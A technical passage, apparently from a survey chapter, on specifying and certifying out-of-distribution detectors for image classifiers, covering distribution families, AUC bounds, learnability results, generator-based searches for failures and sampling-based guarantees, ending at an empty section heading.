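For a family around a reference distribution, the choice of distance matters as much as the radius. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same inputs. It is infinite if the new distribution produces inputs that the reference never produces, so a family based on it contains only different mixes of the reference's cat pictures. Wasserstein distances measure how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, so families based on them can also contain new pictures that lie near the old ones.

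A transformation family applies a known function $T_\theta$ to an outlier. Rotation by up to 10 degrees and brightening by up to 0.05 together take only two parameters and cover changes that small balls around the outlier leave out. But no simple formula turns an image of one cat into an image of another. A generator replaces the formula with a learned function of a latent code, and the specification then depends on how well that function represents real outliers.

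Defining a family through transformations or generators requires specifying both the range of the parameters and which distributions over that range are included. For example, a family might contain every distribution over angles between $-10$ and $10$ degrees, or only those that spread their probability over many angles. The second family can be much easier to certify, because the AUC is an average over outliers.

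### The AUC as an average over outliers

Fix the detector and the in-distribution, and let $w(z)$ be the share of in-distribution inputs that outscore an outlier $z$, counting ties as half:

$$w(z)=\Pr\big(s(x)>s(z)\big)+\tfrac12\Pr\big(s(x)=s(z)\big).$$

The AUC for an out-distribution $q$ is the average of $w$:

$$\mathrm{AUC}(q)=\mathbb E_{z\sim q}[w(z)].$$

In the earlier example with four in-distribution images and four outliers, $w$ was 0.75 for three outliers and 1 for the fourth. The average over the four outliers is 13/16, the same result as counting pairs.

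An average over a mixture is the weighted average of the averages over its components. For two out-distributions $q_1$ and $q_2$ and a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$\mathrm{AUC}\big(\alpha q_1+(1-\alpha)q_2\big)=\alpha\,\mathrm{AUC}(q_1)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{AUC}(q_2).$$

A mixture can therefore never be worse than its worst component, and the same is true of the GAUC. Meinke and colleagues report that the CIFAR-10 version of ProoD has a GAUC of 53.3% on house numbers and 38.2% on smooth noise. An equal mixture of the two test sets has a GAUC of about 45.8%, and no mixture of them falls below 38.2%. Certifying ten types of outlier also certifies every mixture of them.

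Linearity also limits what a proof about distributions can gain over a point-wise proof. Suppose the family contains every point mass in some set of inputs, where a point mass is a distribution that always produces the same input. The lowest AUC among these point masses is the smallest value of $w$ in the set. Spreading probability over several of these inputs cannot lower the AUC further, because an average is never below its smallest term, so the bound for the family is exactly the point-wise worst case. Berrada and colleagues use this fact in their method to search over single points instead of distributions when the quantity to maximise is linear in a freely chosen distribution.

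Suppose a detector wrongly accepts an outlier image when it is rotated by 7 to 8 degrees, and rejects it at every other angle. If the family contains every distribution over angles from $-10$ to $10$ degrees, one member always rotates the image by 7.5 degrees, and the detection rate for that member is zero. If each member can instead put at most 10% of its probability on any one-degree interval, the detection rate is at least 90% for every member. A proof about distributions improves on a point-wise proof only when the family excludes distributions concentrated on the worst inputs. The zero-mean condition on sensor noise excludes such distributions.

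### Point-wise certificates as certificates for a family

Averaged point-wise certificates, such as the GAUC, already cover a family of distributions, the Wasserstein-infinity ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the outlier distribution $q$. This ball contains every distribution that can result from moving each outlier $z$ separately, and possibly at random, to a point $z'$ within $\varepsilon$ of it. The distance $W_\infty$ between two distributions is the smallest $r$ for which one can be turned into the other without moving any probability farther than $r$.

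No outlier can end up at a point where $w$ is lower than its minimum over the outlier's own ball. Every distribution in the Wasserstein-infinity ball therefore has an AUC at least as high as the average of those minimum values. Moving every outlier to its worst point gives exactly that average, so

$$\min_{q':\,W_\infty(q,q')\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{AUC}(q')=\mathbb E_{z\sim q}\Big[\min_{\|z'-z\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}w(z')\Big].$$

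The lowest $w$ in a ball occurs where the score is highest, so the right-hand side is the worst-case AUC that Meinke and colleagues bound, apart from the treatment of ties. ProoD's 53.3% for house numbers is therefore a certificate for the infinitely many distributions that result from changing each of the 1,000 test pictures by at most 0.01 per pixel, whatever the cause.

This family is smaller than the set of all distributions on the 1,000 balls, because each picture keeps its share of the probability. In the earlier table with outliers A to D, the proved ceilings gave a GAUC of 50%. If all the probability could move to the ball around A, where the ceiling is 0.97, only one of the four in-distribution images would be certain to score higher, and the guarantee would fall to 25%. The Wasserstein-infinity ball excludes that case, but it also excludes ordinary days when most outliers happen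 to resemble A.

Both point-wise and distributional methods therefore certify families, and the choice between them comes down to which family and how large.

### Why the family cannot be "all outliers"

An obvious choice is the largest family possible, every distribution that differs from the in-distribution. But this family contains a distribution with 90% in-distribution inputs and 10% outliers that the detector recognises perfectly. In-distribution inputs compared with one another always give an AUC of 0.5, so by linearity the result is

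$$0.9\times0.5+0.1\times1=0.55.$$

If a share $\beta$ of an out-distribution consists of ordinary in-distribution inputs, no detector can achieve an AUC above $1-\beta/2$. This bound approaches chance level as $\beta$ approaches 1.

Concentrated distributions are even worse. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021) gives a one-dimensional example with two in-distribution classes, both Gaussian with variance 1 and with means $-2$ and $2$. The best possible classifier becomes more confident the farther an input lies from zero, so it is more confident on an outlier at 10 than on practically every in-distribution input. A distribution that always produces this outlier therefore has an AUC close to zero.

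Morteza and Li replace the confidence with a score that follows the probability density of the in-distribution, which solves the problem at 10. But the density is highest near $-2$ and $2$, so if every outlier lies at 2, the AUC is again close to zero, even though the detector uses the exact in-distribution density.

One could exclude all such cases by allowing only outliers that the in-distribution never produces. In principle, a perfect detector then exists, which scores everything the in-distribution can produce as 1 and everything else as 0. But a real detector's worst AUC over this family is its AUC on the single worst outlier. Meinke and colleagues dismissed this measure because one mistake brings it close to zero.

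### What a detector can learn without seeing outliers

When outliers never occur in the in-distribution, a perfect detector exists, but it is of little use if it cannot be learned from a finite training set. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines when such learning is possible, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to the AUC. The learner receives in-distribution examples but no outliers, and chooses a score from a given set. A set of possible pairs of in-distribution and out-distribution takes the place of the family. Detection is learnable if, as the training set grows, one algorithm comes arbitrarily close to the performance of the best available score for every pair, at a rate that does not depend on the pair.

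If in-distribution inputs are equally likely to be $a$ or $b$ and all outliers are $a$, the best detector ranks $b$ as more in-distribution and has an AUC of 0.75. If all outliers are $b$ instead, the best detector reverses the ranking and has the same AUC. The training data are the same in both cases, so they do not determine which ranking is better. A detector that ranks $b$ as more in-distribution has an AUC of 0.75 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

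Fang and colleagues turn this observation into a necessary condition. For a fixed score, the AUC is always linear in the out-distribution, and learnability requires the best achievable AUC to be linear as well. The example fails this condition because the best achievable AUC is 0.75 for each of the two out-distributions but only 0.5 for their equal mixture, which is identical to the in-distribution.

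From this condition they derive that detection is not learnable over all pairs of distributions, as long as two of the available scores rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders. This covers any detector worth training. Ruling out overlap between the in-distribution and the out-distribution does not help in general. Learning under the AUC remains impossible if

- for every input, some available score ranks it below all others,
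- the rankings have a finite VC dimension $d$, a standard measure of how flexible a set of functions is, and
- there are at least $(28d+14)\log(14d+7)$ possible inputs, or 128 for $d=1$.

In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees learnability, and neural networks generally have one.

If there are finitely many possible inputs and the two distributions in each pair don't overlap, detection can be learnable under the AUC, but only if the available scores include a perfect one for every pair. There are about $10^{7398}$ possible CIFAR images, so this result is of little practical use.

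A more useful result applies when there are finitely many possible in-distributions, such as a few known datasets. Using classification error instead of the AUC, and assuming inputs within a bounded range, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. The condition requires that, for each in-distribution, a single classifier can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error both on in-distribution inputs and on every out-distribution paired with it. Before trying to certify any family, it is similarly worth asking whether one detector could work for all its members.

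These theorems rule out a training algorithm that would produce a working detector for every possible in-distribution and every set of outliers. A certificate is about one finished detector, and the theorems do not rule out a proof that a particular detector works for a particular family.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition by letting the required number of training examples depend on the distributions. They also allow every possible classifier. Even so, a lack of overlap is not enough, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many in-distributions, and the sample does not reveal which of them produced it. Additional assumptions change the picture:

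| Assumption, besides no overlap | Learnable if the sample size may depend on the distributions | Learnable with one sample size for all |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| More than a distance $\tau$ between in-distribution inputs and outliers | Yes | Yes, if the in-distribution has a limited diameter |
| Gradually changing density of the in-distribution or the out-distribution | Yes | Yes, if the in-distribution has a limited diameter |
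| In-distribution inputs fill a convex region | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| Convex region, and the in-distribution has a density | Yes | No, even with a limited diameter |

Assuming a minimum distance $\tau$ between in-distribution inputs and outliers leads to a very simple detector. Garov and Chaudhuri propose accepting only inputs that cannot be outliers under any pair of distributions consistent with the training data. If the distance is always more than $\tau$, these are exactly the inputs within $\tau$ of some training example. The detector never accepts an outlier from any out-distribution in this very large family, and certifying this requires no analysis of a neural network.

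However, it also rejects every in-distribution input that has no training example nearby. Covering a square with sides of length $10\tau$ takes up to 100 cells with sides of length $\tau$, and each cell needs a training example. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR image, the same calculation gives $10^{3072}$ cells. Photographs occupy only a small part of that space but still usually lie far apart.

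Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that the required gap may exist in the numbers a suitably trained network computes from the image. A family defined by distances between those numbers would be more realistic, but its meaning would depend on the network. They also consider it plausible that practical detectors work because real data have favourable properties like those in the table, but they leave investigating these detectors to future work.

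Assuming that the out-distribution's density changes gradually rules out point masses, so it also keeps probability from concentrating on the worst inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri instead consider families in which probability can shift freely among the inputs that each distribution can produce. They prove that if such a family can also divide arbitrarily large sets of inputs into in-distribution and outliers in every possible way, no single sample size is enough for all its members.

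### Mean confidence, detection rate or AUC

Mean confidence, detection rate and AUC are averages over the out-distribution, so the results about mixtures and point masses apply to each. The three measures differ in how much we can infer about an individual decision from a bound.

Mean confidence needs no in-distribution data and changes smoothly with the input, which makes it the most convenient property to bound. It also limits the share of outliers that the detector accepts. With $K$ classes, a mean confidence of at most $m$ and a threshold $\tau$, that share is at most

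$$\frac{m-1/K}{\tau-1/K}.$$

With ten classes and a threshold of 0.8, guaranteeing a detection rate of 95% requires a mean confidence of at most 0.135, barely above the minimum of 0.1.

Whether the family allows pixels to vary together can greatly affect the detection rate without changing the mean score. In the earlier sensor-noise example, 1,000 pixels each had weight 0.01, the outlier scored 0.3 and the threshold was 0.5. Suppose the noise shifts all pixels together, by $+0.02$ with probability 2/3 and by $-0.04$ otherwise. The mean score is still 0.3, but with probability 2/3 the score rises to 0.5 and the detector accepts the outlier. Acceptance was almost impossible when the errors were independent.

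When the noise is in the input, bounding the average probability of each class, as Berrada and colleagues do, is weaker than bounding mean confidence. A ten-class classifier could be completely certain about every noisy copy of an outlier but pick each class equally often. The average probability of every class would then be 0.1, the lowest limit that all ten classes can meet, yet a confidence threshold would detect none of the copies. A GAUC computed from such averages is therefore not a lower bound on the AUC for individual noisy images. This problem does not arise if the randomness is in the network's weights and the detector averages the class probabilities before computing its score, as Berrada and colleagues do for Bayesian networks.

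An operator usually cares most about the detection rate at a fixed threshold, but this rate is hard to certify because a tiny change in score can turn a rejection into an acceptance.

A bound on the AUC can stand in for a bound on the detection rate, but only if it is very high. When 95% of in-distribution inputs pass the threshold, at most 95% of them can outscore an outlier that also passes. Each accepted outlier therefore costs the AUC at least 0.05 of its share, which gives

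$$\text{detection rate}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1-\mathrm{AUC}}{0.05}.$$

An AUC of 99% guarantees a detection rate of at least 80%, but an AUC of 95% or less does not guarantee any detection. GOOD's house-number classifier has a GAUC of at least 97.3%, so it detects at least 46% of the test outliers under the worst allowed changes. ProoD's 53.3% is too low to guarantee any detection, which is consistent with the attack that reduced its detection rate to zero.

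### A checklist for a specification

1. Fix the score, the threshold and any averaging over random weights or noisy copies. State what share of in-distribution inputs the detector must accept, and on which data.
2. Name the reference outliers and their proportions, and decide whether those proportions may change.
3. State every limit on the allowed changes, including whether pixels may vary together. Check whether the limits contradict one another, leave only one distribution or make one another redundant.
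4. Check whether the family contains a point mass at the worst input. If it does, and the property is an average, a point-wise proof gives the same bound.
5. Estimate how many in-distribution inputs could slip into the family. If a member could consist of 4% in-distribution inputs, no detector can have a guaranteed AUC above 98%.
6. Choose the property and the value that would be useful before computing a bound. For an AUC that has to guarantee detection when 95% of in-distribution inputs pass, that value must be above 95%.
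7. Collect evidence that the inputs the detector will meet really come from the family. For sensor noise, this could mean repeated photographs of a still scene. Berrada and colleagues warn that a guarantee based on a wrong model of the uncertainty can overstate a system's reliability, with potentially catastrophic consequences where safety is at stake.

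## Looking for failures by search and by sampling

A proof has to cover every distribution in the family, so a single distribution that violates the property shows that no proof exists. It makes sense to look for such a counterexample first, because this is usually much easier than proving a bound.

The rules of an annual competition for programs that verify neural networks reflect this difference (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). When two programs disagree about a property, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that demonstrates it, and the organisers run the network on that input. Since 2026, the input has had to meet the specification exactly, because even a small tolerance enlarges the set of allowed inputs and can make a true property look false.

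A counterexample to a claim about distributions must itself be a distribution. If the family contains point masses, one accepted outlier is enough, because the distribution that always produces it has an average score above the threshold. A family of zero-mean noise contains no point mass at the worst image, so a tester has to pick one member of the family, draw many samples from it and show that their average score is too high. For scores between 0 and 1, an average of 0.56 over 10,000 independent draws puts the true average above 0.54 with 99.9% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality, which is enough to refute a claimed limit of 0.5.

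### Searching through a generator's codes

Yoon and colleagues developed Evaluation-via-Generation (EvG), a search for outliers that a detector mistakes for in-distribution data. It looks beyond the small ball around each outlier, in a set they call a variation model. This set contains every image $g(z)$ that a generator $g$ produces from a code $z$ within given limits. They used three variation models:

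- **Affine changes** to a given outlier have five parameters: rotation by up to 45 degrees either way, horizontal and vertical shifts of up to 10 pixels, scaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.5, and shearing by up to 30 degrees.
- **Colour changes** to a given outlier have four: brightness and contrast between 0.5 and 1.5 times the original, saturation between zero and double, and any shift in hue.
- **GAN images** come from StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained on a dataset of outliers. Each code is a point on the unit sphere in 64 dimensions.

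A detector's score usually has many local peaks over such a set, and a search that only ever moves uphill gets stuck on one of them. EvG therefore draws codes at random from a distribution that favours high scores:

$$p(z)\propto\exp\big(s(g(z))/T\big).$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the distribution favours them. As $T$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the codes with the highest score. Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, so Yoon and colleagues used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which approaches it step by step:

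1. Start from a random code and compute the score of its image.
2. Propose a new code by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the current one.
3. Move to the new code if its score is at least as high. If the score is lower by $d$, move with probability $e^{-d/T}$ and otherwise stay.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and keep the image with the highest score of all those visited.

The researchers set $T$ to 1 and scaled each detector's scores to have a standard deviation of 1 on in-distribution images. The search then accepts about 61% of the proposals that lower the score by 0.5, and 14% of those that lower it by 2, which allows it to leave a local peak. (Anyone who wants to reimplement the method should follow the main text of the paper. The acceptance rule in the appendix has the opposite sign, which would steer the search towards images that the detector rejects, and the appendix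 keeps the last image instead of the worst one.)

The experiments used CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution, with house numbers from SVHN and celebrity portraits from CelebA as the outliers. For each detector and variation model, Yoon and colleagues ran 5,000 separate searches, or chains, of 2,000 steps each. With affine and colour changes, each chain started from a different outlier and could only alter that picture, whereas with the GAN, all the chains explored the same set of codes.

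The search uses only the detector's scores, but it needs about 10 million of them. At the speeds reported in the paper, computing that many takes half an hour for GOOD and 74 hours for CSI, the slowest detector in the comparison.

### What the searches found

The table shows AUCs for house numbers, in percent. The column for pixel changes shows the results of an attack that Yoon and colleagues ran for comparison, within the usual ball of radius 0.01.

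| Detector | Unmodified | Pixel changes | Affine | Colour | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD | 94.3 | 71.4 | 56.5 | 66.4 | 51.5 |
| ATOM | 99.6 | 99.2 | 90.8 | 97.4 | 61.6 |
| CSI | 99.8 | 63.0 | 94.0 | 99.2 | 89.3 |
| Outlier Exposure | 99.7 | 56.6 | 75.1 | 95.3 | 62.0 |
| SNGP | 99.4 | 9.6 | 76.1 | 89.2 | 48.8 |

On unmodified house numbers, four of these five detectors are within half a percentage point of one another. The searches show larger differences, but the ranking depends on the variation model. GOOD, which its developers trained on provable limits for tiny pixel changes, beats CSI under pixel changes but loses to it by 37 points under affine changes. Of the eleven detectors with a high AUC on unmodified house numbers, GOOD has the lowest AUC under affine changes. SNGP, a classifier designed to recognise how far an input is from the training data, has the lowest AUC under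 pixel changes but the third highest under affine changes.

These reversals mean that robustness to one family is a poor guide to robustness to another. An engineer who chooses a detector by its certificate for small balls could pick the wrong one if the outliers it meets in use are rotated or shifted rather than slightly noisy.

CSI learns its features without class labels or additional outliers. Yoon and colleagues suggest that it probably resists affine and colour changes because its training uses similar transformations. This is plausible, but they didn't test a version of CSI trained without them. The transformations also can't easily explain the 89.3% on GAN images of house numbers, unless those images differ from one another mainly in position and colour. On GAN images of faces, CSI's AUC was only 48.4%, compared with 77.1% for ATOM. A developer who knows the family in advance can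 train for it, but CSI's results on faces show that this may not help much with other outliers.

The images can be more useful to a developer than the AUC. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes, accepted pink and cyan pictures with high confidence. Another detector, SSD, repeatedly accepted portraits of blond women. The worst images for one detector often fooled detectors of a similar design, but Outlier Exposure and CSI each rejected the images that had fooled the other. Rejecting any input that either one rejects would catch those images, but it would also reject more in-distribution inputs, and a new search against the combination might find images that fool both.

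### The average of many searches and the single worst image

An AUC for GAN images describes only one distribution in the family, that of the outliers that 5,000 chains found. If the family contains every distribution over the generator's codes, it includes a point mass at each code, and the worst case is the worst image. Yoon and colleagues also report MinRank, the number of in-distribution test images, out of 10,000, that the detector scores as more in-distribution than the worst outlier found. Dividing MinRank by 10,000 gives the share $w(z)$ for that outlier, which is therefore an upper limit on any AUC that one could prove for the family.

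| Detector | House numbers: AUC over all chains | House numbers: worst image | Faces: AUC over all chains | Faces: worst image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD | 51.5 | 16.1 | 57.0 | 17.2 |
| ATOM | 61.6 | 15.2 | 77.1 | 12.4 |
| CSI | 89.3 | 68.7 | 48.4 | 32.3 |

The figures for the worst image are averages over five runs of 1,000 chains. On faces, ATOM has the higher AUC over all chains, but its worst image is worse than CSI's. A typical search against CSI quickly finds a fairly bad face, while a few searches against ATOM find a very bad one. An engineer who expects ordinary variation might prefer ATOM, but CSI is the better candidate for a certificate over all distributions of codes.

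Neither is a good candidate in absolute terms. An AUC has to exceed 95% to guarantee any detection when 95% of in-distribution inputs pass, and the highest worst-image AUC in the comparison is 68.7%, for CSI. The search therefore rules out such a guarantee for every detector tested when the family includes all distributions over these generators' codes.

Part of the problem was visible without any generator. Among unmodified house numbers, GOOD's worst picture had a share of 21.4%, and the search through GAN images lowered this only to 16.1%. For ATOM, the search lowered the worst share from 62.0% to 15.2%. Sorting an existing test set by score takes almost no effort and should come before an elaborate search.

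### How far the figures depend on the search

A longer or better search can only lower these AUCs, and those for GAN images depend especially directly on the search budget. Given enough steps, every chain would find the same worst code, and the AUC would fall to the share for that code. CSI's AUC on house numbers would then drop from 89.3% to at most about 69%. The published figure therefore reflects both how robust the detector is and how far the chains get in 2,000 steps.

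A fixed number of codes covers the space more thinly as the number of parameters grows. If a search spread 2,000 codes evenly over a grid, it could try six or seven values of each colour parameter, or four or five of each affine parameter. In 64 dimensions, there would not be enough codes for even two values per dimension. Yoon and colleagues show that their sampler finds worse outliers than coordinate descent, which changes one parameter at a time and gets stuck. That comparison doesn't show how close either method comes to the worst case.

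For CSI and faces, the AUC was 89.0% on unmodified pictures and 89.2% after the search through affine changes. A complete search could not raise the AUC on the same pictures, because the affine family includes the unmodified picture. The two figures may come from different selections of faces, or the chains may have missed the original position and found nothing worse.

The column for pixel changes deserves the most caution. Yoon and colleagues used an attack that relies only on the detector's scores, and they note that it should be weaker than the gradient-based attack in the original evaluation of GOOD. At the same radius, the stronger attacks by Meinke and colleagues left an Outlier Exposure classifier with an AUC of zero against house numbers, compared with 56.6% here, and one ATOM model with 8.6%, compared with 99.2%. The networks may differ, but these gaps make it unwise to conclude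 from this column that ATOM is more robust to pixel changes than GOOD. In 2022, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues likewise criticised earlier evaluations of defended detectors for relying on small perturbations or weak attacks.

Given unlimited steps, a Metropolis–Hastings chain is mathematically guaranteed to come arbitrarily close to every code and so find the worst case, but the guarantee sets no bound on the number of steps needed. For example, a detector might reject an outlier under all affine changes except when each of the five parameters falls in one particular fiftieth of its range, which for the rotation is an interval of 1.8 degrees. This region makes up $50^{-5}$ of the parameter space, or about three parts in a billion. If the score is flat everywhere else, nothing guides the chain towards the region, and its chance of entering within 2,000 steps is below one in 150,000.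 Even if all 5,000 outliers had the same weak spot, the whole experiment would have at most a 3.2% chance of finding it. Proving that no such region exists requires information about the score between the visited codes, which the search doesn't provide.

### Whether the failures are outliers

A counterexample also has to be something the detector should reject. House numbers and faces are safe choices when the in-distribution data is CIFAR-10, because none of its ten classes contains either, and rotating or recolouring them doesn't change that. CIFAR-100 would be a riskier source of outliers, because a generator trained on its pickup trucks might produce a picture that fits CIFAR-10's truck class, and a detector should accept that picture.

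Yoon and colleagues had a different problem with search, which sometimes found codes that made the GAN produce noise instead of house numbers or faces. This didn't happen when they sampled codes in the ordinary way, and they found no method to prevent it. They kept the noisy images because, they argued, noise isn't in-distribution either. That is correct if the claim covers everything the generator can produce, but if the claim is only about house numbers, a failure on noise should not count against the detector.

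Studies of test generators for ordinary classifiers suggest that invalid inputs become more common as the tested system improves. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) cites an earlier assessment by Riccio and Tonella, in which people judged inputs that had caused errors. These inputs were more often invalid when the generator had targeted a high-quality system than a low-quality one. A good system makes few mistakes on valid inputs, so a larger share of the errors found comes from inputs at the edges of the generator's range. Anyone who uses a search to reject a specification should therefore check that the images are valid before trusting the result.

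More recent generators help somewhat. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) searched the codes of several kinds of generator, including diffusion models, for images that classifiers get wrong. In preliminary experiments, keeping each code within the range of values seen in ordinary use was essential for producing valid images. A specification has to include this restriction in its definition of the family, because a certificate for the restricted codes would not cover the others.

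Recent work on out-of-distribution detection has often used generated outliers to train detectors instead of looking for a finished detector's worst case. *BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) moves the features of training images just across a boundary between classes and uses a diffusion model to turn them into pictures. On its CIFAR-100 benchmark, with the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, the trained detector accepted 10.67% of outliers on average, compared with 40.31% for the best earlier method. *GOOD* (2025), unrelated to the certified detector of the same name, steers a diffusion model towards outliers directly. It avoids changing the codes that describe an image's content, because small changes to them can shift the picture disproportionately and unpredictably. Such shifts would also hamper a search like EvG, which relies on small steps.

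### What independent draws can prove

A search concentrates on the worst inputs and does not measure how common they are. Independent random draws from a single out-distribution can bound the rate of misses (outliers that the detector accepts) without any analysis of the network.

If the detector misses a share $p$ of the distribution, the probability that $n$ independent draws contain no miss is $(1-p)^n$. With $n=3{,}000$ and $p=0.1\%$, this is just under 5%. A tester who sees no miss in 3,000 draws can therefore state with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.1%. In general, the bound at confidence $1-\delta$ is

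$$p\le 1-\delta^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

If there are $k$ misses, the bound is the largest $p$ for which the binomial probability of $k$ or fewer misses is at least $\delta$. Three misses in 3,000 draws give a bound of about 0.26%. *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (2025) uses a similar bound for detectors hidden inside a vision model, and notes that the result depends only on the number of samples when no errors occur.

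The formula doesn't depend on image size or network depth, so the method works for any detector that can process a few thousand inputs. The draws must be independent, and the tester must fix the detector, the threshold and the distribution before looking at them. Each step of an EvG chain depends on the one before, so even ten million steps without a miss would give no bound of this kind.

Search can also find a detector's failure on a generator's outputs when sampling finds none, and both results can be correct. The GAN of Yoon and colleagues produced noise during their search but not in ordinary sampling. If that noise were the only output a detector accepted, thousands of random codes might produce no miss, and the bound on the miss rate would be correct. The detector would then pass for a family containing only the ordinary distribution over codes but fail for a family containing every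 distribution over them.

### From one distribution to a thousand

Suppose the specification lists 1,000 out-distributions, such as house numbers under 1,000 combinations of lighting and camera. Testing each with 3,000 draws isn't enough. If the detector missed exactly 0.1% of the inputs from every distribution, each test would have a 5% chance of finding no misses, so about 50 of the 1,000 distributions would wrongly appear to be below the limit.

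The union bound solves this by dividing the allowed error probability. The chance that at least one of 1,000 bounds is wrong is at most the sum of their individual chances, so each may fail with probability $0.05/1{,}000$. The number of draws needed from each distribution is then

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(1000/0.05)}{-\ln(1-0.001)}\approx 9{,}900,$$

provided that none of them is a miss. The number per distribution grows slowly: a million distributions would need about 16,800 draws each. But the total grows from 9.9 million draws to almost 17 billion. As with the AUC, the result also covers every mixture of the listed distributions at no extra cost.

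A list is finite, but an angle or a brightness can take any value in a range. For example, each member of a family might rotate random house numbers by one fixed angle between $-10$ and $10$ degrees. Testing 201 angles, a tenth of a degree apart, bounds the miss rate at those angles but not at the ones between them, such as 7.05 degrees. Covering those requires a limit on how much the score can change between neighbouring angles, which has to be derived from the network. With 64-dimensional codes, even the list becomes impractical, since two values per dimension give $1.8\times10^{19}$ combinations.

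Sampling can cover a continuous family if its members spread their probability widely enough. Let $q$ be the distribution of house-number images rotated by an angle drawn uniformly from the whole range, and let each member of the family draw the angle uniformly from a one-degree interval instead, with one member for every such interval. Any set of images is at most 20 times as likely under a member as under $q$, so each member's miss rate is at most 20 times that of $q$. If about 60,000 draws from $q$ produce no misses, then with 95% confidence the miss rate is at most 0.1% for every one-degree interval. Intervals of a hundredth of a degree require 6 million draws, and no number of draws is enough for single angles.

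Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, extend sampling to infinitely many properties of one distribution. For each sampled input, they record the classifier's confidence and the distance to the nearest input on which its prediction changes. They want to be able to say, for any confidence level $\kappa$ and distance $\rho$, that few inputs have a confidence of at least $\kappa$ but a distance below $\rho$. A union bound would be useless here because there are infinitely many pairs $(\kappa, \rho)$.

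They use an $\epsilon$-net instead, which is a sample that contains at least one point from every set in a given collection whose probability is at least $\epsilon$. If the sample contains no input with high confidence and a short distance, the probability of such inputs must be below $\epsilon$. The required sample size depends on the VC dimension of the collection, which is 2 here, not on the number of pixels or classes. Their formula gives about 77,600 draws for $\epsilon = 0.1\%$ at 95% confidence, about 26 times as many as for a single property. Combining this result with a bound on how often high confidence occurs limits the probability that a confident input has a short distance.

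The result would suit an engineer who hasn't yet chosen a threshold, but it applies only to the distribution that supplied the sample. If the distances come from an attack, as the method allows, the guarantee covers only what that attack would find, and the true distance to a changed prediction may be shorter.

### Sampling the wrong distribution

All of these bounds need samples from an out-distribution. Prashant and Easwaran (2023) try to bound the rate of accepted outliers without such samples in *PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection*. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which usually means a guarantee that an error rate is below some $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$.

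Their detector uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a code, here 16 numbers, and can also turn random codes into images. They trained it on 1,600 pictures from the driving simulator CARLA, all from one stretch of road in dry, bright conditions. The detector measures how densely the codes of 200 in-distribution pictures are packed around a new input's code, and rejects the input if the density is below a threshold. They set the threshold at the fifth-lowest density among the 200, which corresponds to rejecting about $\beta=2.75\%$ of in-distribution inputs.

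To obtain the guarantee, they draw $N$ codes from the distribution that the VAE has learned, count the number $r$ that the detector rejects, and compute

$$\varepsilon=\frac1N\Big(r(1-\beta)+\ln\tfrac1\delta+\sqrt{\ln^2\tfrac1\delta+2r(1-\beta)\ln\tfrac1\delta}\Big).$$

The table shows their results for $\delta=10^{-6}$.

| Codes drawn | Codes rejected | Share rejected | Reported bound |
|---|---|---|---|
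| 100 | 5 | 5.00% | 41.41% |
| 1,000 | 45 | 4.50% | 10.09% |
| 10,000 | 436 | 4.36% | 5.59% |
| 100,000 | 4,301 | 4.30% | 4.57% |
| 1,000,000 | 43,235 | 4.32% | 4.33% |

Prashant and Easwaran say the bound limits the probability that the system mistakes an outlier for an in-distribution input. However, the VAE learned its distribution from in-distribution pictures, so the sampled codes represent dry, bright scenes on the familiar road. Rejecting one of these codes is a false alarm, so the method bounds the rate of false alarms.

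A detector that accepts everything would reject none of a million sampled codes, so the formula would give a bound of about 0.003%, although the detector misses every outlier. A detector that rejects everything misses no outliers, but its bound would be close to 100%. The derivation goes wrong by replacing the probability that an accepted input is an outlier with the probability that an in-distribution input is rejected. Prashant and Easwaran make this change because they consider it infeasible to learn and sample from the distribution of outliers. The paper shows examples of CARLA outliers, such as scenes in rain or on other roads, but reports no miss rate for them.

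The formula has a problem even as a bound on rejected inliers. Without the factor $1-\beta$, it is a valid, standard Chernoff bound. Prashant and Easwaran added the factor because they assumed that a share $\beta$ of the recorded rejections are mistakes by the detector, but $\beta$ is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector should reject. As the sample grows, the formula approaches 97.25% of the true rejection rate, which is too low. For a million codes it gives 4.31%, which is below the observed 4.32%, though the paper's table lists 4.33%. The valid version gives 4.43%.

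The valid version would still apply only to codes drawn from the VAE. Real pictures reach the detector through the encoder, and their codes may be distributed differently. The detector rejected about 4.3% of the sampled codes instead of the intended 2.75%, possibly because of such a difference or because the threshold was set with only 200 pictures.

The sampling could serve the intended purpose if the images came from a different source, such as a generator trained on rainy scenes. One could run the complete detector on images drawn from that generator and count those it accepts. The count would give a binomial upper bound on the miss rate for that generator's rainy scenes, but not for darkness or another road.

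### Guarantees from in-distribution data since 2025

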